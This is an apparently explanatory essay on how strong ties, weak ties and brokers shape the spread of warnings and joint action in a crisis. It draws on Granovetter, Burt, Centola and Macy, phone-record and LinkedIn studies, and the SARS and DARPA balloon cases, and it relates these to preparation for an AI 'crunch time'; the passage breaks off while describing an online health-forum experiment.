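# Strong ties, weak ties and brokers in crisis coordination

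## The basic ideas: strong ties, weak ties, closure and brokers

In social network research, a tie is a relationship between two people through which information, help or influence can pass. Ties matter a great deal in a crisis, which is a surprising event with high stakes and little time, where routine procedure is not enough. People in a crisis learn what has happened, and act on it, largely through those they already know. This raises the question of whether it is better to know a few people one trusts or many people slightly when something unexpected happens. Sociologists have studied versions of that question for half a century, though mostly in calmer settings such as job searches and company careers.

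The question bears on advanced AI because some people who work on its risks expect a "crunch time", the last months or years before AI transforms the world, when they expect urgent decisions to fall close together. The 2023 forum post *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* cautions that this period could last a day or five years, or never come. It also points out that a crunch time known to a single AI laboratory would be very different from one known to 5% of the educated public, so it matters a good deal who hears from whom.

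Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that there might be perhaps a year or less between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. She wanted people to spend the time before this decisive period on things with long lead times. Trust between people in different organisations is plausibly one of them, since nobody can acquire years of shared experience in a week. By April 2026, *It's Crunch Time*, from the podcast newsletter The Cognitive Revolution, described crunch time as "arguably here now".

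### Tie strength and bridges

The usual starting point is Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), which scholars had cited nearly 70,000 times by its fiftieth anniversary, according to Stanford Report's *50 years on, Mark Granovetter’s ‘The Strength of Weak Ties’*. The paper offers less proof than its fame suggests. Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, notes that it contains no formulas and only a handful of statistics, and suspects that many who cite it have not read it carefully.

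Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how far they confide in each other, and the services they do for each other. He thought the combination was "probably linear", meaning that the four could be weighted and added up, but he set no weights and left measurement to later research. Close friends and long-standing colleagues have strong ties, and acquaintances have weak ones. He counted the tie between neighbours who merely nod to each other in the street as absent, although he allowed in a footnote that in a disaster it might be worth distinguishing such negligible ties from no tie at all. Later researchers measured strength with whatever data they had, such as how recently two people had met or whether one called the other a friend or an acquaintance, so two studies of "weak ties" may not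 be about quite the same thing.

His central argument concerns three people. Suppose that A is close to both B and C. Granovetter gave three reasons to expect that B and C will also come to know each other:

- **Time.** If A spends 60% of the time with B and 40% with C, and the two are independent, all three will be together 24% of the time.
- **Similarity.** People tend to resemble their close friends. B and C both resemble A, so they probably resemble each other, and are more likely to get on once they meet.
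- **Consistency.** Psychologists who study cognitive balance hold that people want their feelings to agree with those of their good friends. If B and C know of each other, anything short of a friendly tie between them would be a strain.

All of these pressures are weaker when A knows B and C only slightly. So the least likely arrangement is one in which A is close to both B and C, but they have no tie to each other. Granovetter called this the forbidden triad and assumed, for simplicity, that it never occurs.

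His conclusion from this supposition is that every bridge must be a weak tie, although many weak ties are not bridges. A bridge is a tie that is the only path, or the only short one, between two parts of a network. If A has strong ties to both B and C, then under the supposition B and C know each other. News can travel from A to B through C in two steps, so the tie between A and B is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which is improbable except in a very small group.

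Granovetter used the example of a rumour. If someone tells all their close friends, and the friends do the same, many people will hear the rumour two or three times, because close friends share friends. If people also lose some enthusiasm with each retelling, the rumour may die out inside a few cliques. A rumour passed through acquaintances travels further. He inferred that removing the average weak tie from a network would hinder the spread of information more than removing the average strong one.

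This argument depends on the forbidden triad being rare. Granovetter acknowledged that "never" was an exaggeration, and claimed only that his results should hold to the degree that the triad tends to be absent. He had some evidence from James Davis, who had analysed 651 sociograms (charts of who chooses whom within a group) and found that the triad occurred less often than chance would produce in 90% of them. This is fairly good support for groups whose members can all meet one another, but it is little evidence about cases where A has a close friend in another country and visits alone. B and C may then never meet, so a strong tie can be a bridge.

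The sociologist Noah Friedkin ran a more direct test, which Granovetter discussed in a review of the follow-up research, *The Strength of Weak Ties: A Network Theory Revisited* (1983). Friedkin surveyed 97 scientists in seven biology departments of one American university and found eleven bridges among them, all of which were weak ties. Since 69% of all the ties were weak, the probability of this by chance was about 1.7% (0.69 to the eleventh power). The result is striking, but it rests on only eleven bridges. Friedkin also counted a tie as weak when only one of the two scientists reported talking with the other about current work, which differs considerably from Granovetter's four-part definition.

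In his 1983 review, Granovetter stressed that he had never claimed a special value for weak ties in general, a point that popular accounts often leave out. Only those that act as bridges have this value, and weak ties matter because they are more likely than strong ones to be bridges. He added that most weak ties may not be bridges. For instance, an acquaintance met through a close friend usually moves in the same circle as the friend and hears the same news.

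Evidence on earnings fits this reading. Eugene Ericksen and William Yancey studied 1,780 adults in the Philadelphia area and found that people with little education who got their jobs through weak ties earned less than others, while well-educated people who did so earned more. Granovetter's explanation was that poorer people's acquaintances are often just friends of their friends or relatives, whereas the acquaintances of managers and professionals connect them to other circles. He conceded that nobody had yet checked this against detailed accounts of how people had used their ties. This matters for crisis preparation because a hundred new contacts from the same conference circuit may add hardly any bridges.

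Friedkin also objected that a bridge is a possible route for information but not necessarily a likely one, which matters in emergencies. If regular communication depends on several short paths between people, a single acquaintance linking two groups may occasionally pass on something important and otherwise pass on nothing. Granovetter accepted the point and called the evidence for his theory encouraging but inconclusive, since researchers had to show both that bridges are weak ties and that something important flows across them.

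### Closure and structural holes

Granovetter's argument is about reach, while Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, was more interested in what makes people behave well towards one another. Part of his answer was closure, the degree to which a person's contacts also know one another. Suppose A deals with B and C and harms them both. If B and C are strangers, each has to punish A alone or put up with the harm. If they know each other, they can act against A together, or one can reward the other for punishing A. Coleman concluded that reputation cannot arise in an open network, where the people who deal with A never talk to one another about A.

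His best-known illustration is the wholesale diamond market in New York. A merchant there would hand another merchant a bag of stones to examine in private, with no formal insurance against having good stones swapped for bad. The merchants lived in the same part of Brooklyn, went to the same synagogues and often married into one another's families, so a thief would have lost all of those ties. Coleman also compared favours to credit slips. Someone who helps a colleague gains a claim on future help, but the value of that claim depends on how trustworthy the people around them are. Coleman used the term "social capital" for the useful side of social structure. But a form of social capital that helps with some actions may be "useless or even harmful for others". For example, a community with strong norms may discourage innovations that would have benefited everyone.

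Ronald Burt, another American sociologist, argues that the value of a network lies in its gaps. He calls a gap between two groups that have no direct ties a structural hole, and a person or organisation that links others across such a gap is a broker. Burt explains in *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* that people on either side of a hole may be aware of one another but are absorbed in their own activities and so hear different things. He compares two imaginary people, James and Robert, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. All of James's ties are inside a single group of 17. Robert belongs to the same group but also has a tie to someone in each of two other groups. Robert hears more varied news, hears it earlier, and has a say in whether and on what terms the groups come together. Burt would therefore consider Robert's network better, while Coleman would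 prefer James's because his contacts can act together against anyone who exploits him.

Robert's two outside ties are strong, and Burt's claim does not depend on ties being weak. Someone whose close friends work in several unconnected organisations would be at least as good a broker as someone with acquaintances there. Granovetter would reply that close friends are hard to keep separate because they tend to meet each other.

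The closure and brokerage accounts conflict partly because Coleman and Burt looked at different outcomes. Coleman's main evidence concerned pupils who drop out of school, and adults who all know one another can plausibly keep a teenager in class. Burt studied five sets of company employees and found that those whose contacts spanned structural holes had better evaluations, earlier promotions or higher pay. In four of the five sets the rewards went to individuals, which is good evidence that brokerage benefits the broker. In the fifth, managers at a manufacturing firm gave better ratings to quality-improvement teams whose members had contacts across structural holes in the rest of the company. This suggests that groups can benefit from brokerage too, although improving quality in a factory is very different from responding to an emergency. To reconcile the two accounts, Burt proposed that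 brokerage brings in new information and opportunities, while closure inside a team lets its members use them.

### Two groups of five

These ideas are easier to compare in a small network of two teams, A1 to A5 and B1 to B5. Everyone in a team has a strong tie to everyone else in it, which makes 10 ties per team. A1 and B1 are acquainted, and nobody else knows anyone in the other team, so the network has 21 ties in total.

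If the tie A1–B1 lapses, all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of people from different teams lose contact. Cutting a tie inside a team separates nobody, because the two people still have three colleagues in common, and messages take at most one extra step.

| Tie removed | Number of such ties | Pairs separated | Pairs with a longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| A1 or B1 with a teammate | 8 | 0 | 6 |
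| Two other teammates | 12 | 0 | 1 |

Any message from A2, A3, A4 or A5 to any of the five people in the other team has to go through A1, so A1 stands between 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of people. B1 also stands between 20 pairs. The other eight people stand between none, even though each has four strong ties, only one tie fewer than A1.

Closure inside each team is complete. If A3 breaks a promise to A4, the other three will soon know, and A3 has a reputation to lose. Only A1 on the A team deals directly with B1, so if B1 breaks a promise to A1, the other members of the A team cannot add to the pressure on B1.

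Now suppose that A1 and B1 become close friends. If the forbidden triad never occurred, B1 would have to get to know A2 to A5, and A1 would have to get to know B2 to B5. With these eight new ties, A1–B1 would no longer be a bridge, because a message could also go from A1 to B1 through A2. The teams would be much harder to separate, but they would start to hear the same things. Real friendships do not spread so mechanically, but the example shows why strengthening a tie can change its place in the network as well as its reliability.

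Groups sometimes choose to be connected by only a single bridge. Coleman cites a 1986 newspaper report on radical students in South Korea, who organised themselves in small study circles of people from the same school, home town or church. Members of different circles never met, and the circles communicated through an appointed representative, to make it harder for the police to detect them. Having a bridge that was easy to cut protected the students, whereas two teams responding to the same emergency usually need a connection that is hard to cut.

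### Four tasks in a crisis

The best network depends on what people need from it. A crisis involves at least four tasks, and each may need different ties.

People have to hear of the event, and one contact is enough for that. For spreading the news, the tie A1–B1 matters more than any other in the example. When A2 learns something and tells the whole team, and the others pass it on to one another, A3 hears it four times, but the B team hears nothing until A1 tells B1.

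They also have to decide to act, and a single message may not persuade them. B2 may want to see several colleagues act first, which means B2 has a threshold above one. Gabriel Weimann studied conversation in an Israeli kibbutz of 280 members. Granovetter reports that Weimann found weak ties carried new ideas from one group to another, but most of the influence on decisions came through the strong ties within each group.

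Some people will need help that demands a lot of the helper, such as a week of unpaid work or support that puts the helper's job at risk. Granovetter acknowledged that strong ties have the advantage here, because close friends are more motivated to help and usually easier to reach. Closure also gives the helper some assurance that the favour will be returned. A2 can reasonably ask A3 for this kind of help but can hardly ask B4.

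Groups that have never worked together may have to coordinate in a crisis. This takes more than passing on one piece of news, because someone has to carry requests and objections in both directions for as long as the crisis lasts. In the example, only A1 and B1 can do this. If A1 is ill, asleep or happy to keep the teams apart, the other four members of the A team cannot reach anyone in the B team. If A2 and B2 also knew each other, the teams could lose any one tie or any one person and everyone else would still be in contact.

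## How news of a surprise reaches the people who need it

Network researchers call the spread of news a simple contagion because one contact is enough to pass it on. As the two-team example showed, bridges determine how far news spreads, but its speed depends on how often people use them. Suppose any two teammates have a 50% chance of talking in a given hour, while A1 and B1, who are only acquaintances, have a 1% chance. The average wait is one divided by the hourly chance, which is two hours for teammates and 100 hours, or about four days, for A1 and B1.

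More bridges would shorten the wait. If ten separate pairs of people across the teams knew each other, the chance that at least one pair talked in a given hour would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the average wait would fall to between ten and eleven hours. A1 could also remove the wait by phoning B1 as soon as the news arrived. Most research on communication concerns ordinary times, when people use their ties at the usual rate, but an emergency gives them a reason to call.

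Granovetter supported his argument about the reach of weak ties with two older experiments. In one of them, Rapoport and Horvath asked 851 pupils at a Michigan junior high school to list their eight best friends in order. Starting from random samples of nine pupils, they followed the first and second choices until no new names came up, then did the same with lower-ranked choices. They reached the fewest pupils through first and second choices and the most through seventh and eighth choices, presumably because best friends tend to name one another.

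In the other experiment, people sent real messages. Stanley Milgram and his colleagues asked them to get a booklet to a stranger by passing it to someone they knew personally, who would pass it on in turn. Only 12% to 33% of the booklets arrived, depending on the study, so a message may not get through even when a path exists. In one study, white senders had to reach a Black target. When the first Black person in the chain was an acquaintance of the white sender, 50% of the chains reached the target, compared with 26% when that person was a friend. The senders chose whom to ask, so the difference may partly reflect how well they chose.

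### Evidence from job searches

The best-known figures on weak ties come from Granovetter's interviews with professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Fifty-four of them had found the new job through a personal contact. He asked how often they had been seeing that contact at the time:

| Frequency of contact | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least twice a week | 9 | 16.7% |
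| Less than twice a week but more than once a year | 30 | 55.6% |
| Once a year or less | 15 | 27.8% |

Most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, which could explain these numbers. Donald Light raised this objection with Granovetter before the paper came out. If someone has 10 strong ties and 90 weak ones, and each is equally likely to bring news of a job, 90% of the news will come through weak ties. Granovetter replied that one could just as well expect news to flow in proportion to the time people spend together, in which case much more of it would come through strong ties. He had no data on how many acquaintances people have, and conceded that the objection remained open.

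He also traced where the contacts had got their information. In 39% of cases it came directly from the employer, whom the job changer already knew, and in another 45% it passed through one intermediary. The few people who heard through longer chains tended to be young and at risk of unemployment, and their contacts rarely put in a word for them. To trace how valuable news reaches someone, then, it may be enough to look at that person's contacts and the people those contacts know.

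LinkedIn has since made a much better test possible. Between 2015 and 2019, it randomly assigned users to different versions of the algorithm behind "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new contacts. Some versions led people to form more weak ties than others did. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups could not be due to sociable or ambitious people having different networks to begin with.

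The researchers who analysed the experiments did not observe job tips directly. They counted a job as having passed along a tie if one person worked at a company, the other joined it at least a year later, and the two had by then been connected for at least a year. Strong ties appeared more useful in the raw data, but the result reversed when the researchers used the experiments' random variation. New ties were more likely to lead to a job as the number of mutual contacts rose to about ten, and less likely beyond that. When the researchers measured tie strength by how many messages two people exchanged, the weakest ties helped most.

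Moderately weak ties did best, at least when strength was measured by mutual contacts. Weak ties had the clearest advantage in industries that use a lot of software and information technology, while strong ties did better in less digital ones. The users who saw the suggestions were slightly younger than other users and more active in their job searches.

In the job-search experiments, contacts who had a few acquaintances in common with the job seeker helped most, probably because a contact with none has nobody to vouch for either side, while one with dozens knows little that is new. A few mutual acquaintances would also help someone decide whether to believe an alarming message. But a job search lasts months, and the experiments provide no direct evidence about warnings that matter within hours.

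### Seven million ties between phone users

In *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*, Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues examined a whole network rather than individual searches. They took 18 weeks of call records from a mobile operator with about 20% of one country's market, and counted two customers as tied if each had called the other at least once. This gave 4.6 million people and 7.0 million ties. They measured a tie's strength by the total time the two people had spent on the phone to each other.

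For each tie they also calculated how far the two people's contacts overlapped:

overlap = n / ((k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) − n)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of contacts the two people have, and n is the number they have in common. In the two-team example, A1 and B1 have an overlap of 0 because they share no contacts. A2 and A3 share all three of their other contacts, so their overlap is 3 / (3 + 3 − 3) = 1. Granovetter's triad argument implies that overlap should rise with tie strength, and it did for about 95% of the ties. The exceptions were the strongest ties, between people who spent nearly all their phone time on each other.

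The researchers then deleted ties from the network to see when it would fall apart. The main connected part shrank gradually when they deleted the strongest ties first, but when they started with the weakest, it held together for a while and then suddenly broke into small pieces. This strongly supports the idea that weak ties hold a society together. However, the break came only after they had deleted about 80% of all ties, or about 60% when they started with the ties that had the least overlap, so a network of this kind can lose many acquaintanceships before its parts lose contact. The records also contained only ties between two customers of the same operator, which the researchers estimate is about one phone tie in 25, so the percentages for the full network would probably be different.

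People can be connected to others who have the news and still wait a long time to hear it. Onnela and colleagues simulated news spreading from one randomly chosen person, assuming that people were more likely to pass it on to those they usually talked to for longer. The news spread much more slowly than it did when they ran the simulation with all ties equally strong. It spread quickly through one community and then stalled, sometimes for a long time, until somebody happened to pass it across a weak tie to the next.

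Most people in the simulation first heard the news through a tie of intermediate strength. Weak ties seldom carried it because people seldom used them, and strong ties mostly led to people who already knew. The typical "intermediate" tie amounted to only around 100 seconds of calls in 18 weeks, and most people would call someone they spoke to that little an acquaintance. The result is therefore closer to Granovetter's view of weak ties than the researchers suggested when they presented it as a contrast.

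The outcome also depends on the assumption that people pass on news in proportion to how much they normally talk. Cui, Yang and Zhou (2012), in *Roles of Ties in Spreading*, varied that assumption by simulating spreading on six networks, where each informed person contacted one neighbour at a time, with an adjustable preference for strong or weak ties. Spreading was fastest in all six when people favoured weak ties. Favouring strong ties increased the share of people affected in the long run, because in this model people could recover and catch the contagion again from those around them. Such reinfection suits influenza better than a single piece of news, which people do not forget within hours, so the result on speed is more relevant to a warning.

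People may also use their weak ties more purposefully than total call time suggests. In *Attention on Weak Ties in Social and Communication Networks*, Weng, Karsai and colleagues (2015) studied Twitter reposts, emails at the energy company Enron, and mobile phone calls. Strong ties carried most of the traffic in all three. But the attention people gave each contact, estimated from that contact's share of their activity, was high for both very weak and very strong ties. The researchers suggest that people go to very weak ties for information and very strong ones for company. This is plausible, although they counted messages without judging how important the contents were.

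### New facts from acquaintances and from friends

Acquaintances may be better placed to bring news from outside a person's circle, but close friends talk far more often. Aral and Van Alstyne argued in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (2011) that strong ties can therefore bring more new information in a given period. Bandwidth, the volume of communication between two people, tends to fall as a person's contacts become less connected to one another, partly because such contacts meet less often and feel less obliged to share what they know.

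They illustrate the point with two imaginary people. Alex has two acquaintances, Isaac and Jake, who do not know each other. Beth has two close friends, Kim and Lauren, who are close to each other. Isaac and Jake each know four facts, with none in common, while Kim and Lauren know the same four facts. In one day, Alex gets two messages from each acquaintance and Beth gets three from each friend. Every message contains one fact, and nobody repeats a fact they have already told.

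Alex learns 2 + 2 = 4 new facts. Beth learns three from Kim. Each of Lauren's three messages then has a one in four chance of containing the fact that Kim left out, so Beth can expect 3 + 3 × ¼ = 3.75. Alex is slightly ahead, as Granovetter and Burt would predict, but small changes to the example put Beth in front:

| Situation | New facts per day for Alex | New facts per day for Beth |
|---|---|---|
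| Starting case | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex gets one message from each contact, Beth four | 2 | 4 |
| Isaac already knows half of Jake's facts | 3 | 3.75 |
| Each contact knows 12 facts | 4 | 5.25 |
| The facts change between Beth's talks with Kim and Lauren | 4 | 6 |

In general, if Beth gets m messages from each of two friends who know the same N facts, she can expect m + m(N − m)/N new ones. With three messages from each friend, she can expect more new facts than Alex once her friends know five facts instead of four. The last row of the table assumes she talks to Kim first and Lauren later. If she talks to both throughout the day, she can expect about 4.9 new facts, still more than Alex's 4.

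A fast crisis seems at first to resemble the last two rows, because there is a lot to know and it goes out of date quickly. Aral and Van Alstyne contrast roof repair with stock trading. A roof needs work only about every 20 years, so a roofer can rely on occasional word from acquaintances, but in stock trading a small delay can be costly. They also point out that acquaintances are likely to tell their own close friends first, and that people share sensitive matters mainly with those they trust. Telling an acquaintance that a piece of software exists is easy, but explaining how to use it takes much more time.

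However, the example treats all facts as equally valuable, and the first news of a crisis may be a single fact that only one circle knows. If that fact is one of Jake's four, Alex has a 50% chance of hearing it that day, while Beth has no chance, however often she talks to Kim and Lauren. Acquaintances therefore matter most before the alarm is raised. Afterwards, when people need frequent and detailed updates, a close friend near the event is more useful than several acquaintances, but a close friend who also lacks information is of very little use.

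Evidence from real messages fits this division fairly well. Aral and Van Alstyne analysed emails at an executive recruiting firm with 14 offices, where 87% of eligible staff took part, and found that bridging ties sometimes brought less new information than ties within a close group. Aral and Dhillon (2019), in *Unpacking Novelty*, found the same trade-off in a year of emails at a digital media company. They distinguished the total amount of new information from its uniqueness, meaning how much it differed from what a person's other contacts were sending. Strong ties within a group brought more new information in total, while weak bridging ties brought the most unique information. Both studies cover office email in normal times, so they are only indirect evidence about emergencies.

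### Phone calls after a bombing

In *Collective response of human populations to large-scale emergencies*, Bagrow, Wang and Barabási (2011) used the phone records of about ten million subscribers in a western European country to compare eight emergencies with eight concerts and festivals. The emergencies included a bombing, a plane crash, an earthquake and a blackout. For each event, they identified the people who made calls from the scene, the people outside it whom those callers reached, the people whom this second group reached, and so on.

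After the bombing, the number of people making calls near the scene rose by 232%, while calls per person rose by only 36%. Most of the extra calls therefore came from people who would not normally have been on the phone at that hour. Calling peaked almost at once and returned to normal in about two hours.

In every emergency the researchers studied, people at the scene were more likely than usual to make their first call to a "friend", defined as anyone they had been in phone contact with during the previous three months. That definition includes plumbers and distant colleagues, so the finding shows that people turned to existing ties, but not that those ties were strong. *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017), which used phone records from around an explosion, provides more direct evidence that people called those closest to them.

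How far the news travelled depended on the event. Calling was unusually high among people up to three steps away from the scene after the bombing, and up to two steps away after the plane crash. The earthquake and the blackout, which were less threatening, had little effect beyond the direct contacts of those affected. *Information spreading during emergencies and anomalous events* (Bagrow, 2017) reports that the peak of calling after the bombing moved outward from group to group over about 20 minutes. Calling after the plane crash followed no such clear order, possibly because the media were covering it and relatives already knew who was travelling.

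Comparing the raw sizes of call chains would be misleading. The chain from the bombing started with 750 people and reached 5,099 in total, while the chain from one concert started with 5,134 and reached 81,125, largely because the concert lasted nine hours. Bagrow and colleagues therefore compared the chains from each event with those the same people set off in ordinary weeks, and adjusted for how busy the phone network was. After this correction, the chains were at least as large as normal in all eight emergencies, though only barely in one storm, and smaller than normal at all the concerts and festivals.

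These records are the best evidence that a shock can overcome the trapping in the simulation by Onnela and colleagues, since people three steps away heard within minutes. But nobody knows what the callers talked about. Many of them may have been telling their families that they were safe, and the researchers assumed that anyone who spoke to an informed person became informed. People who quickly call their friends may also not reach anyone who can deal with the problem. If all of A3's closest contacts are in the A team, A3's first four calls will not help the B team.

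An evacuation began about an hour before one explosion in the data. Calls from the area rose when the evacuation started, but the increase did not spread beyond the evacuees' direct contacts until after the blast. Bagrow and colleagues concluded that people tend to react to disasters and seldom pass on news in advance. That is a lot to infer from one case, and the evacuees may not have known how serious the danger was. Still, the case gives reason to doubt that a warning will spread on its own before any harm is visible.

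### A question about Guangzhou and ten red balloons

In early February 2003 a schoolteacher in California heard from an acquaintance in an online chat room for teachers. The acquaintance lived in Guangzhou, in southern China, and said that hospitals there had closed and people were dying. The teacher asked Stephen Cunnion, a doctor she knew, whether he had heard of an epidemic. Cunnion searched the archives of ProMED, an email service on which health workers share reports of outbreaks, and found nothing. On 10 February he sent ProMED the message he had received and asked whether anyone knew more. ProMED published his inquiry the same day as its first posting on the disease later named SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome).

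The news travelled from Guangzhou to ProMED's readers in only a few steps, at least one of which relied on a weak tie between people who had met online. Nobody in the chain needed to be an expert on China, but Cunnion had to know where to send the question. ProMED gave him thousands of readers at once, more than he could have reached through any private circle of acquaintances.

The ProMED posting put readers only about a day ahead of the Chinese authorities, who reported 305 cases and five deaths in Guangdong province the next day. The outbreak had begun about three months earlier, in November 2002. Acquaintances in other countries could have passed on the news at any time in those months, but apparently it either did not reach them or went no further.

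Cunnion and the teacher passed on the news without payment. Payment was central to a 2009 contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA offered $40,000 to the first team to locate ten red weather balloons that it put up in public places across the mainland United States on 5 December. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, having recruited about 4,400 people in the days before.

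The team had set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The first person to report its correct position would get $2,000, whoever had invited that person would get $1,000, and the inviter's inviter would get $500, with each further payment half the one before. Since 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … never exceeds 4,000, the $4,000 would cover a chain of any length. Anything left over went to charity.

An ordinary reward for finding a balloon gives people a reason to keep quiet, because anyone they tell becomes a competitor. Under MIT's scheme, someone in Boston could earn $1,000 by inviting a friend in Texas who lived near a balloon. This made it worthwhile to contact distant acquaintances, ties that people seldom used in the phone data. A prize can therefore encourage people to use neglected bridges, at least when organisers have time to announce it beforehand and can define exactly what they are looking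 for, but in a real surprise they can usually do neither.

### Rumours travel by the same routes

Rumours spread through a wide network as readily as facts. The MIT team received more than 200 balloon reports, but only 30 to 40 were accurate. Some of the others were deliberate fakes meant to mislead the competition. The team checked reports in several ways, such as comparing a balloon's reported location with the location of the sender's IP address. It also knew there were exactly ten balloons, and anyone nearby could go and look. Few people have these advantages in an emergency.

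False alarms also spread through phone calls. One of the eight emergencies that Bagrow and colleagues studied was a sonic boom from a jet, which residents and the first media reports took for an explosion. The 3,556 people who made calls from the area set off a chain that reached 11,575 people in total, about 3.3 for every caller at the scene. For the plane crash, which killed many people, the figure was 3.5. The callers' mistake was reasonable, because they had heard a real bang and had no better explanation.

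Public posts can make the problem worse because each one may reach thousands of people. Bagrow examined Twitter activity after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, focusing on people who had posted from within three kilometres of the site. Mentions of these people rose sharply right after the attack. A second, higher peak followed a few hours later, mainly because users were reposting one person's report that the police had a suspect in custody. That person had been close to the scene and had seen a real arrest, but it was unrelated to the bombing. Checking whether the source was a genuine eyewitness would therefore not have caught the error.

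Hearing a report from several people is a weaker check than it seems, because they may share a source. If Kim tells Lauren that the police have a suspect and both then tell Beth, Beth has heard it twice from one source. Two unconnected acquaintances, such as Isaac and Jake, are more likely to have learned of it independently, which is another advantage of having contacts who do not know one another. A close friend at the scene can help by answering the phone and going to find out. It is probably best to have many acquaintances who can raise the first alarm and a few trusted people in different places who can check it.

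Cunnion handled an unconfirmed report well by passing it on as a question and including the original message, so ProMED's readers could see that it came from a chat room and judge it accordingly. But people remember his inquiry because the epidemic was real, and they remember the MIT team because it won. Thousands of other teams entered the same contest and did not find all ten balloons. There is no comparable record of the questions about strange illnesses that led nowhere, or of the true warnings that stopped with someone who did not know whom to tell. Without one, nobody can tell from these two successes how often a chain of acquaintances will work.

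## How a warning turns into joint action

People who hear a warning and believe it may still do nothing until others act. Suppose the A team and the B team run the same software, and A3 discovers that it is dangerous. The B team learns of this as soon as A1 tells B1. But switching the software off will delay B2's work and annoy B2's manager, and most of the danger will remain if everyone else leaves it running. B2 may also think that more colleagues would have stopped using it by now if the danger were real. If the other four members of the B team reason the same way, the whole team can know of the danger and still keep the software running.

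### Thresholds and complex contagion

A person's threshold is the number of contacts who must act before that person does. For a simple contagion such as news, the threshold is one. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), by the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy, uses the term complex contagion for spread in which people act only after contact with at least two others who have acted.

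A threshold of two means that B2 must hear from two different people. If each message had an independent 10% chance of persuading B2, five messages from B1 would have a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance. But with a threshold of two, messages from B1 alone won't persuade B2, however many B1 sends.

Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might wait for others before acting. Some actions, such as strikes, are worthwhile only if enough others join. An unproven claim becomes more credible when several people act on it. Centola and Macy cited evidence that doctors were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. Taking part in something controversial seems more legitimate once friends have done so. Finally, people in crowds excite one another. Centola and Macy added that people may not believe a surprising story until a second source confirms it. A strange enough warning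 may therefore spread more slowly than ordinary news, even when passing it on takes no effort and carries no risk.

An action can have a high threshold even if it takes little effort. In March 2013, nearly three million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign within a week to show support for same-sex marriage. Bogdan State and Lada Adamic, two researchers at Facebook, compared this with the spread of popular photos. *Complex contagions*, a later review by Centola, reports that people typically shared a photo after seeing one friend do so, but most changed their profile picture only after several friends had. Both actions took a few clicks, but State and Adamic explained the difference by noting that the equals sign could start a quarrel with friends who disagreed.

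Contacts who have not acted can also matter. If B2 needs to see two people act, extra contacts can only help. But if B2 needs to see 40% of contacts act, that means two out of five, or 20 out of 50. Centola argues that well-connected people tend to act late on contentious matters because so many of their contacts are visibly doing nothing. If so, it may be a mistake to begin a risky campaign by trying to win over the best-known person in the field.

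### Three ties in the right places

Suppose that everyone in the B team has a threshold of two, and that all five people in the A team have already switched the software off. Each morning, the members of the B team look at what their contacts had done by the previous evening, and decide whether to follow. What happens depends on the ties between the teams:

| Ties between the teams | Who acts in the B team |
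|---|---|
| A1–B1 | Nobody |
| A1–B1, A2–B1 | B1 on day 1, and nobody after that |
| A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | Nobody |
| A1–B1, A2–B1, A2–B2 | B1 on day 1, B2 on day 2, and B3, B4 and B5 on day 3 |

With only the tie A1–B1, B1 sees one person act and waits. A second tie to B1 gets B1 to act, but the other four then see only B1 acting, so they wait. With the three ties in the last row, B1 acts after seeing A1 and A2 act, B2 acts after seeing A2 and B1, and the remaining three act after seeing B1 and B2. These ties form a wide bridge, a set of overlapping ties between two groups that lets a person in one hear from more than one person in the other.

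The third row also has three ties, but each leads to a different person, so nobody in the B team sees two people act. If the teams formed three ties between them at random, the chance of a pattern that gets the whole B team to act would be about 43%. For two teams of 50 in which everyone still knows all their teammates, the chance would be about 6%. Large organisations are therefore unlikely to get a wide bridge from a few chance acquaintances.

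A higher threshold requires many more ties. If everyone has a threshold of *a*, the first person in the B team needs *a* ties to the A team, the second needs *a* − 1 because the first is now acting too, and so on. The total is *a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1 = *a*(*a* + 1)/2, which is three ties for a threshold of two, six for three and ten for four. Centola and Macy derived this formula for people arranged in a ring, and it also holds for a team whose members all know one another.

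They mainly disputed Granovetter's claim that weak ties carry "whatever is to be diffused" further than strong ones. They accepted this for news but denied it for risky or demanding action. A long tie connects two people who have no contacts in common, so it is a narrow bridge. The lack of shared contacts makes it useful for spreading news, but also means that nobody else is there to reinforce the message.

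Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with ties to their eight nearest neighbours. They then replaced a growing share of these local ties with random ones, without changing how many ties each person had. Each increase in random ties made a simple contagion spread faster. With a threshold of two, a very small share of random ties had no effect and a somewhat larger share sped up the spread, but above about 10% the contagion almost always failed. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%. Each run reached either at least 99% of the population or less than 1%.

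So even in this model, some long ties help a complex contagion if enough local ties survive, which is a milder conclusion than the phrase "weakness of long ties" suggests.

Centola and Macy also gave a minority of people enough influence to persuade all their neighbours single-handedly, but wide bridges were still needed. This was partly because they held average influence constant, which made everyone else less persuasive. Still, the result fits the everyday observation that a famous person can win over their own circle without the change spreading further.

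### An online health forum

When they wrote the paper, Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. Centola later tested the underlying idea in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people through health websites and assigned each a fixed set of six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies, but received an email whenever one of them joined a new online forum for rating health resources. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement anyone received.

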